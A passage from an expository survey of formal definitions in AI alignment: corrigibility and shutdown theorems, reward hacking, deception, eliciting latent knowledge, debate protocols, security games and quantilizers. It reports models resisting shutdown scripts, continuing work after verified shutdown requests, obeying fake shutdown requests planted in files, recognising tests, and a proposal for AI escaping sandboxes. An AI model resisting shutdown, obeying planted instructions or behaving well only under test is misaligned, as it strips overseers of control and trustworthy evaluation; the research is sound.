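Here ε measures the errors in learning and planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the discount factor, the value the agent places on a reward one step away relative to the same reward now. The 2025 theorem assumes that three safety margins each exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, that sum is more than 4α₄. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9.

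An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead. Even then, the sum in brackets exceeds 400 million when T is 10, so the errors would have to be minuscule for the bound to rule anything out. The guarantee covers only very impatient agents, and Thornley's third theorem had already described a conflict between patience and accepting shutdown. A version that Nayebi published in February 2026 adds a penalty for changes to the agent's own values.

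Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever break the rules. An agent could run some other program and misbehave only if that program stops, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps is efficient, but that is too strong if the probability of misbehaviour has to be exactly zero. An agent might guess a 100-digit number at random and misbehave only if the guess is right, and no feasible number of trial runs would reveal this. Trial runs can still show that misbehaviour is rare. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs under the same conditions.

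*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) deliberately drops requirement 3 and gives the system the goal of shutting itself down. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes and can reach the shutdown button by escaping the inner one. The paper's informal theorem is that developers will never create a dangerous AI, because a weaker one will first escape the inner sandbox and shut itself down. This assumes that capabilities never jump past that stage, and that developers stop building stronger systems once an AI has shut itself down this way. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that no engineer can guarantee the last assumption. It cites the difficulty of these theorems as a reason to regulate AI agents through outside permissions and barriers that do not need the agent's cooperation.

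### Whose request counts

In the 2015 model, the programmers control the shutdown button, but today's AI agents mostly receive requests as text, which anyone might have written. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and measured how seven models responded across 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks. Some models verified the signature but carried on, explaining that they had work to finish.

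Without signatures, the models had to guess whom to obey:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request (command-line tasks) | Obeyed a fake request planted in a file or query result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When signatures were available, Fable 5 complied with every genuine request on those tasks. A definition of accepting shutdown therefore has to specify whose requests count and how the agent can recognise them. Cryptography already has an accepted definition of digital signatures that can supply this part.

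Researchers have converged on a problem and most of its requirements, but not on a definition. Later work builds on the 2015 list. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and Nayebi's paper both restate its five requirements, and Thornley uses a shorter version. But Thorstad joins Conitzer in rejecting requirement 3, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage its own shutdown. The rival formal definitions have not turned out to be equivalent either. Nayebi proved that an agent can be corrigible and still harm the human on average, or benefit the human without being corrigible.

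### Reward hacking

Developers often train a system to maximise a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what they want. Reward hacking happens when the system improves its proxy score by doing worse at the real task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

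J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. The missing kitchen is worth only 1, so leaving it out can hide a difference between two policies but never reverse one. The proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random:

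| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The same argument shows that almost every proxy is hackable. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and doesn't score all policies equally. Then some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. By each measure, any third policy is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst policies. Suppose that lottery gives the best policy with probability 0.6 by the true reward but 0.8 by the proxy. A lottery with probability 0.7 is then better than the third policy by the true reward and worse by the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. The two probabilities must therefore always match, so the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

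Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for policies that depend only on the current situation, a case this argument does not directly cover. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not avoid this result. Useful unhackable proxies always exist if the robot has only a finite list of policies, but learning systems usually search a continuous range.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls its own definition "arguably too strict". The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to discover a policy that scores badly on dishes but solves climate change. Because nearly every proxy counts as hackable, the definition cannot help a developer choose between two of them.

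*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the trained system with a baseline, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to be correlated with the true reward under the baseline policy. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy does worse than the baseline:

J_true(π) < J_true(π_base).

A robot that cleans only the attic is hacking its reward if the baseline robot earns a true reward of 1.5, but not if the baseline earns 0.5. This definition is closer to what people mean by reward hacking, and a useful proxy can pass its test. But applying it requires measuring the true reward, and developers use proxies because they usually can't measure it. Fairness researchers had the same trouble measuring the distance between two people. The newer definition works best in experiments where the researcher has written down the true reward.

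### Deception

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed that a system deceives a target about a claim if the claim is false, the system does not believe it, and the system intentionally causes the target to believe it. They defined belief and intention by what the players do in a causal game, a diagram showing which variables affect which others and what each player can see.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates these definitions with an example involving two agents, S and T. S is usually strong but occasionally weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. S's best policy is always to defend, and T's is to attack only if S retreats. When a weak S defends, T acts as it would if it knew S was strong, so by the definition of belief, T falsely believes that S is strong. The test for intention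 is whether S would still bluff if T were never going to attack. S would instead switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak, so it must have been bluffing to prevent the attack.

Defining belief by behaviour avoids arguments about whether machines have minds. But the researchers decided what S knows in this game when they drew the diagram, and nobody has such a diagram for a large neural network. Suppose a maintenance system tells inspectors that a cracked bridge is safe. If it also sends its own lorries by another route, it seems to have detected the crack, so the report looks like a lie. If it only writes reports, its ordinary behaviour may not show whether the report was a lie or a mistake. Until researchers agree on how to determine what a network believes, two of them could apply the definition to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

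### Reporting what the system knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, posed this as a separate problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the cameras will be wrong, and the problem is how to get that information out of the model.

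Suppose the cameras guard a diamond, and developers train a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label 10,000 recordings with the correct answer. One possible reporter answers from the model's information, while another predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both score 100 per cent, but if a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, only the first will reveal the theft. If people mislabel 50 of the recordings, training favours the second reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes and still scores 100 per cent, while the first scores 99.5. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same ambiguity in language models, where training may not favour the truth over what the questioner thinks is true.

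Defining an honest reporter as one that reports what the model knows is not precise enough, because the model may store its information in millions of numbers, none of which stands for "diamond" or "still there". The Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A definition of honesty has to specify which of these mappings is correct. Semantic security needed no such mapping, because the message m is a known string and anyone can read its first bit. The center's 2021 report offered many approaches but no definition that the center thought adequate, so work on this property has not yet reached the stage at which rival definitions could converge.

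Nayebi's theorem has this gap too, because its truthfulness term, U₃, assumes that every statement the agent can make comes with a list of the situations in which it is true.

### Definitions first, or experiments first

In his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth argues for starting with definitions. He defends researchers who think alignment will make little progress until somebody answers basic questions, such as what it means for part of the world to optimise something. Wentworth wants what he calls True Names, mathematical definitions that still capture the intended concept when a powerful system optimises against them. Developers with only a rough idea of what a goal is may miss some of the goals hidden inside a network.

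Cryptography's successes partly support him. A cryptographic adversary optimises against a definition, and semantic security has withstood such adversaries for over forty years. But Goldwasser and Micali had concrete failures to learn from, such as Lipton's trick with the marked cards. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) explains that the field is neither quite mathematics, where the axioms need not describe anything real, nor quite science, where observations come first. That leaves researchers with few ways to discover that they have defined the wrong thing.

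Shutdown experiments have already exposed mistakes of this kind. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. Some of the resistance apparently came from confusion about conflicting instructions. The 2015 model cannot represent this confusion because its agent always knows what the button means.

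Researchers also need experiments to learn which theorems matter. Thornley's results apply to agents with stable, consistent preferences, and whether training produces such agents is an empirical question. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Paul Christiano expects training to make agents increasingly open to correction, that others fear it will produce agents that protect their goals, and that no result yet shows who is right. Skalse and colleagues, who began with a definition of reward hacking, also called for extensive empirical work on when it occurs.

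AI systems that prove research-level theorems make some of this work much faster. Cryptographers took years to find the contrived protocols that exposed the flaw in the first definition of zero knowledge. A researcher can now ask an AI system to construct an example of an agent that satisfies a proposed definition of corrigibility but still copies itself before shutting down. If the system finds one, a person still has to decide whether the definition is wrong or the example is harmless.

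Proof checkers have a related limit. They can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but they will also accept a theorem that holds only when γ is below 1/9. Someone has to think to ask which agents the assumptions leave out. An AI system could answer that quickly, but people still have to decide which agents the definition should cover.

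## 2018 to 2026: interactive proofs and security games for AI systems

Some researchers have borrowed cryptography's methods more directly. In an interactive proof, an efficient verifier questions a far more powerful prover without trusting it. People are in much the same position as the verifier when they must judge an AI system's work on problems they could not solve themselves.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one system, Alice, might say Alaska and the other, Bob, might say Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service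 takes only two weeks. The judge follows a single line of argument, made up of the best points each side could find, and doesn't have to consider every destination.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Nobody can prove this about people, but Irving and colleagues proved what perfect debaters could achieve if the judge were an efficient algorithm H. With one statement x from Alice and no reply, the judge can settle any question in NP, because x can be a written proof. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins the debate about question q when

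there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn of a debate adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits the judge must check in such a debate grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

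In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters competed to convince it.

### A debate over a long calculation

A calculation starts at 1 and repeatedly squares the number, adds 1 and keeps the last three digits. The first eight results are 2, 5, 26, 677, 330, 901, 802 and 205. Alice claims that the eighth is 305. Bob knows she is wrong, but the judge has time to check only one step.

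1. Alice must state the fourth result. She gives 677, which is right, so the mistake is in the second half, and Bob chooses that half.
2. Alice must state the sixth result. She gives 901, also right, and Bob again chooses the later half.
3. Alice gives 802 as the seventh result. Bob challenges the last step, from 802 to 305.
4. The judge computes 802² + 1 = 643,205, which ends in 205, and Alice loses.

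If Alice had lied about the fourth result, Bob would have chosen the first half. Whenever her final result is wrong, at least one half contains a wrong claim, so Bob can always choose that half and keep narrowing until he catches her. A computation of a million steps would take 20 rounds.

But Bob had to run the whole calculation to know where to look, and the 2018 theorem covers calculations with exponentially many steps, which no real system could run.

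### Debaters with limited time

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, required the honest debater to win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited time. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. For some c above 1/2 and s below 1/2, the protocol must satisfy two conditions:

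- Completeness: if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the right answer is no and Bob is honest, the judge accepts with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

The black box is also why the protocol needs two debaters. Shamir had proved that an interactive proof with a single prover can settle any problem in PSPACE, but his theorem fails when the computation consults a black box. Human judgement has to be treated as a black box because nobody can write out its code.

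Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a computation of T steps that uses S units of memory, halving debates like the one above need about T log T steps from the debaters and S log T from the judge. The number of questions for a human does not depend on T. If the judge can also question separate copies of each debater, Alice can write out the whole computation at once. Bob then names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step.

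People can answer the same question differently, so another theorem models human judgment as an oracle that answers at random. Suppose a debater is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it predicts that three-quarters of people would call the study flawed. If the other debater objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the prediction. Small errors in such predictions can add up, so the theorem assumes that changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K² but not with the length of the task.

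The published protocol takes 192d² × log 100 samples to settle one disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1 this is about 20 million. A more careful analysis could presumably lower the number of samples, but even if it stays constant as tasks grow, it may still be too large to be practical.

The protocol also covers only arguments that a patient person could check from beginning to end. Alice has to write out every step, although the judge reads almost none of them.

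### Arguments that hide their flaws

Alice could save most of that writing by breaking her answer into a few broad claims and defending only the one Bob challenges. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes and Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that she is wrong. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which without factoring N. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had already appeared in experiments.

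*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into q smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that claim for d rounds, until a human judges the last claim. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong.

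Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so she can't profit from a flaw she can't find. In general, the proof gives Bob probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, in the sense of outcome indistinguishability, Dwork's definition of a trustworthy prediction.

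An honest Alice needs two assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be ρ-stable. This means that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × δ, even if the errors occur together. For questions drawn from a fixed distribution, the theorem then guarantees:

- Completeness: if each assumption holds for a random question with probability 1 − γ, Alice has a strategy that, with probability at least 1 − 2γ, gets a question on which her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
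- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Bob's reply takes a number of steps proportional to q × 2³ᵠ × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and he may consult Alice's strategy at each step. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable argument.

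Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if training comes close enough to the best strategies for this game and each assumption fails with probability at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4, ten rounds (d = 10) and ε = 0.01, this guarantees 95 per cent accuracy only if each assumption fails on at most about 2.4 questions in a billion, and training has to be about as precise. Debate may work under much looser conditions, but experiments would have to show that.

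The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability with conditional probabilities, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

### Sampling the claims

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers, a majority, support some conclusion. If a majority do not support it, at least 17 of her 66 don't, so Bob has more than a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't by picking from the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 do, her majority claim is false if just one of them doesn't, so Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as 1 in 50.

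The protocol therefore lets Bob reject an argument that is too fragile. If he doesn't reject it, he picks a smaller claim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure without knowing which claims are false. If Alice's original answer is wrong, he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing her in a debate of d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so 5,000 debates give him a more than 99 per cent chance of catching her at least once. Checking every claim at the bottom of the argument would take 99⁵ checks, or about 9.5 billion.

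This guarantee holds for each question, while the 2025 one holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, so Bob no longer needs to tailor his reply to Alice's strategy, which should make training more stable.

Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers, so no such protocol can do much better. If one false claim among 99 is enough to make an argument fail, ρ is 99 and sampling doesn't reduce the human work. Many contracts and computer programs are like this, because one misplaced comma can do serious damage. Debate about them needs an opponent who can find the mistake.

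*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to proofs with a single prover. Li and colleagues report that Lijie Chen and others made these proofs work with human judgement when errors in a small fraction of the human answers don't change the result, or when the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is another form of stability.

### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024 Noga Amit, Goldwasser and others proposed self-proving models, which must prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. For example, a model might output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as its proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so none is larger than 53.

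The verifier's soundness does not depend on how the developer trained the model. A badly trained model fails to produce proofs, but it has only a small probability of getting a wrong answer accepted. This is a stronger guarantee than debate offers, but it requires someone to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes this limitation and studies verifiers that are themselves trained. If the verifier is a person, the guarantee is weaker still, because the classical theory assumes the verifier does every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the effect of a human reviewer's mistakes.

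### A security game for AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) starts with syntax, as is usual in cryptography. Its AIOracle, which can represent a classifier, a chatbot or an agent, has three kinds of algorithm. GENERATE_DATA selects training data from a source, and LEARN uses the data to update a model. After one or more rounds of these, INFER takes the model, a prompt and a context (such as instructions and retrieved documents) and returns a result.

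A predicate φ(prompt, context, result) equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless. If someone asks about their next meeting and is told that it is the one after their current meeting, the answer is correct but not useful, so it fails φ. An AIOracle is p-complete if its result satisfies φ with probability at least p on prompts and contexts that any efficient algorithm chooses without seeing the model.

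In one version of the security game, the adversary sees everything:

1. The game trains the model with GENERATE_DATA and LEARN.
2. The adversary receives the model and the source, and chooses a prompt and a context.
3. The game runs INFER on them.
4. The adversary wins if φ(prompt, context, result) = 0.

The adversary's advantage is

Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p).

If the system fails 2 per cent of the time when not attacked and 30 per cent of the time when attacked, the adversary's advantage is 0.28. The system is secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above some small ε. The full game also lets adversaries tamper with the training data. Another rule excludes trivial wins, such as teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can.

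Villa and colleagues use this game to analyse a system in which a "creative" AIOracle proposes a result and a "boring" one accepts it or replaces it with a blank. Their reduction turns any attack on the system into an attack on one of the two AIOracles, so the system's failure rate is at most the sum of theirs. If they fail 1 and 2 per cent of the time, the system fails at most 3 per cent.

This works only if a blank counts as acceptable whenever the boring part correctly rejects an answer. If the creative part always gives useful but harmful answers and the boring part correctly rejects them all, neither has failed at its own task, but the user never gets any help. The boring part may also have to be large, since Sarah Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters much weaker than a model cannot guarantee its safety on their own.

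Another of their theorems concerns a privacy game in which an adversary chooses all but one of n training examples and offers two options for the last. The game trains a model using one of the options, and the theorem assumes the adversary can tell from the model which one was used with probability at most 1/2 + ε. The proof swaps the labels in a cat-and-dog classifier's training data one at a time, as in the hybrid argument for encryption. Each swap has little effect, but after all n the classifier should have reversed its answers. Its accuracy can therefore be at most 1/2 + nε, which is hardly better than a coin toss if ε is negligible.

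Villa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual approach to keeping training data confidential is incompatible with usefulness. Differential privacy never required a negligible ε, because that would also make the results useless, and with a million examples an ε of 0.001 puts no limit on accuracy.

A chain of reductions in cryptography ends in a well-studied problem such as factoring. In this framework, the chain ends in two smaller AI systems that must already be secure, and nobody has proved that any general-purpose AI system is secure. Villa and colleagues also state that φ cannot be implemented. People may disagree about who won this game, whereas anyone can check whether an adversary guessed an encrypted bit.

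### Stating what the judge should check

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that theorems about interactive proofs require a mathematical statement for the verifier to check. He asks how anyone would formalise the statement that an AI "will be nice and will do what I want", and whether that isn't "like, 90% of the problem".

The oracle in the 2023 debate paper, which stands for human judgement, partly removes the need to define terms such as "flawed study". The debate is about a formal statement, that a specified procedure would end in yes if people answered its questions of judgement. The guarantee is therefore agreement with human judgement, including its mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. Their approach also suits a particular piece of work, such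 as a literature review, better than a claim about everything a system will ever do.

The UK AI Security Institute hosted the workshop where Aaronson gave this talk. In 2025, its alignment team had published a research agenda that gives theorems a smaller role. The team planned to sketch whole arguments that a system is safe, look for gaps, and turn as many as possible into precise problems for specialists such as complexity theorists. The team started with methods for training honest systems, such as debate. Theory would describe the best strategies in the training game, and experiments would show whether training reaches them. This division of labour is sensible, but people still have to judge informally whether the whole argument covers what they care about.

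### Systems that recognise a test

Aaronson also points out that any model a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing. The model may continue to behave well after release, or it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. An encryption algorithm runs the same way in a security game as anywhere else, but a language model can look for signs that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well after saying that it was being tested.

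The adversary in Villa and colleagues' game may choose a prompt that looks exactly like ordinary use, so a model that misbehaves only outside tests does not count as secure. An experiment may miss such a model because testers can try only some prompts, and more trials will not help if the model detects every test.

Testers could instead try to make tests indistinguishable from real use. Suppose no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart with an advantage above 0.01, and misbehaviour is easy to recognise. The model's rate of misbehaviour can then differ by at most one percentage point between tests and real use, because otherwise an algorithm could tell them apart by running the model and checking its conduct. Testers can get closer to this for everyday requests by reusing real ones, but staging a convincing opportunity to do serious harm is much harder.

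The protocols differ in how much they rely on testing. In the 2018 proposal, debates can stop once training ends, so users must hope the system keeps answering as it did in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the second debater running and trust an answer only if that debater doesn't object, though both systems might behave differently once no human is judging. A self-proving model has to convince its verifier every time, so it gains nothing by recognising a test.

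### A conjecture about explanations

Researchers could also rely less on tests if they could explain a network's behaviour from its internal structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* is about whether such explanations always exist. It starts from mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

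The center's formal version concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, and a random output ends in five zeros 1 time in 32. If the outputs were random, the chance that none of the 1,024 ended in five zeros would be less than one in 100 trillion. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

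The conjecture is that some efficient verifier V, given a circuit and a short advice string π, meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P, there is a π such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

The advice string acts as an explanation, which may be weaker than a proof because V can accept a few circuits that lack the property. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

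The center had rejected an earlier version about circuits that always output 1, because a verifier could have met its conditions by trying a few random inputs, without explaining anything.

A trained network's performance is also a surprising property, because a random network does far worse. The center hopes to find explanations of this performance that a computer could use to estimate the risk of rare failures, even if no person could understand the explanations. The center may change direction if the conjecture is false. If it is true, short explanations exist, at least for these circuits, but researchers would still need to find them.

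The conjecture does not define honesty, obedience or any other alignment property, so it needs neither φ nor a human oracle. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* argues that, given one more plausible assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar have worked out which kinds of random neural network the question makes sense for. Aaronson suspects that when a network does have such a property, the reason will usually be inscrutable, but he likes that the question has an answer.

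## 2016 to 2026: bounding added risk against a trusted baseline

A security game for AI systems needs a rule that decides whether each result is acceptable, and nobody knows how to write one. Differential privacy avoids a similar problem by limiting the effect of one person's data without listing the possible harms. Some alignment researchers similarly choose a baseline, such as how a trusted person would act, and limit how much more harm an AI system can do than the baseline would.

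### Choosing from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) contrasts it with an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. If the latter's only task is to make money on the stock market, its score gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution D, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It keeps only the best-scoring actions, up to a total probability of q, and picks among them at random in their original proportions. Suppose a person would put some savings in a bank with probability 50 per cent, in an index fund with probability 40 per cent, in technology shares with probability 9.9 per cent, and in a fraudulent scheme with probability 0.1 per cent. Expected profit rises in that order. A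 maximiser always chooses the fraud. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses the shares 99 per cent of the time and the fraud 1 per cent of the time.

The fraud became ten times as likely, and no action can do worse than that. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under the baseline, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions drop to zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a, then

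Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

This holds for every measure of harm c, so the designers never have to write c down.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee can score better. If a rule P satisfies the inequality for every possible c, it must satisfy it when c is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all the others. The inequality then becomes P(a) ≤ D(a)/q, so P must respect the cap on every action. To maximize expected score under these caps, a rule must raise the best action to its cap, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

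With q = 0.1, the factor of 10 equals e^ε for an ε of about 2.3. But differential privacy limits how far a probability can rise or fall, while a quantilizer can reduce an action's probability to zero, as it did with the bank. A quantilizer also limits harm rather than information, so the action it chooses may reveal anything. The larger difference is in the baseline. Differential privacy compares against a database without Alice's record, which is by definition the right comparison for her privacy. A baseline for conduct must already be safe, because a limit of ten times a serious risk gives no useful protection.

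The guarantee also fails if harms and benefits can cancel out. Suppose half of a fund manager's usual trades do 100 units of harm that the score leaves out, and the other half do 100 units of unscored good. The baseline does no harm on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select exactly the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if the unscored effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation of the baseline has any guarantee. In his experiments with three simulated games, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise a flawed score, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

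### Six steps or one plan

Suppose a whole episode of work has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster under the baseline. If an agent quantilizes each step at q = 0.1, each step can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten times as likely. After six steps the factor can reach 10⁶, and the bound on the chance of disaster is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1, which guarantees nothing. This is the composition rule of differential privacy again, with each step adding ln 10 ≈ 2.3, for a total of 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. If the agent instead ranks whole plans and quantilizes once, the factor stays at 10 and the chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000, however many steps the plan has.

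An agent that must choose step by step can keep the total factor at 10 by being less selective. Over six steps it can use q = 0.68 (0.68⁶ is about 0.1) and discard roughly the worst third of actions each time. Over 100 steps it can discard only the worst 2.3 per cent at each step, which leaves it hardly better than the baseline.

Taylor gave an extreme example of how steps that look safe individually can be dangerous together. A program buys or sells one share every minute, and the baseline is a coin toss. Another computer happens to record the trades as 0s and 1s, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. No trade is more than twice as likely as under the baseline, yet the sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI.

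*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for decisions with many steps by assuming that the harm at each step is independent of the other steps. Total harm is then the sum of the harm at each step, so ten times the baseline's harm at every step is ten times its harm in total. This assumption is least reliable for the disasters people most want to prevent, such as fraud or computer attacks, because they usually consist of steps that would be harmless separately.

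Quantilizing whole plans takes a lot of computing. In a simple version, the agent draws ten plans from the baseline and carries out the one with the best score. As in the copyright method that serves the best of 64 answers, the number of draws limits how much likelier any plan can become, so the same bound holds. To find a plan as good as the best in a million, the agent needs about a million draws, and the bound on harm grows in proportion to the number of draws. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. This is a fair account of what the theorem guarantees, but it is too pessimistic as a prediction, because the best plans need not be the harmful ones.

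### An average in place of a maximum

Developers of language models already keep systems close to a baseline, but they measure closeness differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a base model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate them. The training maximises

E[U] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where U is the predicted rating, π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

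KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio that a quantilizer caps. Since the cap is 1/q, a quantilizer's KL divergence from its baseline is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 for q = 0.1. But a small KL divergence can still allow a very large ratio for a particular answer. Suppose a model gives some answer with probability one in a billion, and training raises that to 1 per cent while keeping the relative probabilities of all other answers the same. The answer is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 because the trained model gives that answer only 1 per cent of the time.

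The difference matters most for rare disasters. If the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. A policy with the same KL divergence of 2.3 but no cap on the ratio can have a chance of about 20 per cent.

### Rewards with heavy tails

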